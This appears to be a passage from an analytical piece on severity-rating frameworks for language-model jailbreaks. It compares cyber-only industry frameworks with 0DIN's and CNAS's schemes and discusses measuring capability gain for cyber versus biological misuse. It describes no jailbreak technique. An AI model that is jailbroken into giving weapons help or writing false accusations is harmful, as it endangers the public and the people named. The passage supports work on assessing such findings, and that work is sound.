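Both industry frameworks cover only cyber misuse, so a critical rating for a cyber jailbreak has no equivalent for a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies already handle reports about these two dangers differently, and that outside pressure explains the difference better than severity does. 0DIN's score and CNAS's axes cover more than cyber misuse, and 0DIN added seven scoring attributes in March 2026 for kinds of harm it had left out.

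Cyberattacks are a practical place to start because an assessor can give the same code to a scanner, an older model and a jailbroken model, and check which finds a real flaw. Nobody can safely compare recipes for a pathogen this way, so a rating of capability gain in biology would be based on substitute tasks or experts' opinions.

Like leakage, capability gain is a poor measure when the words themselves are harmful. Anyone can write a false accusation without a language model, so a jailbreak that produces one would score zero, even though the accusation does the same damage to the person it names whether a model or a human wrote it.
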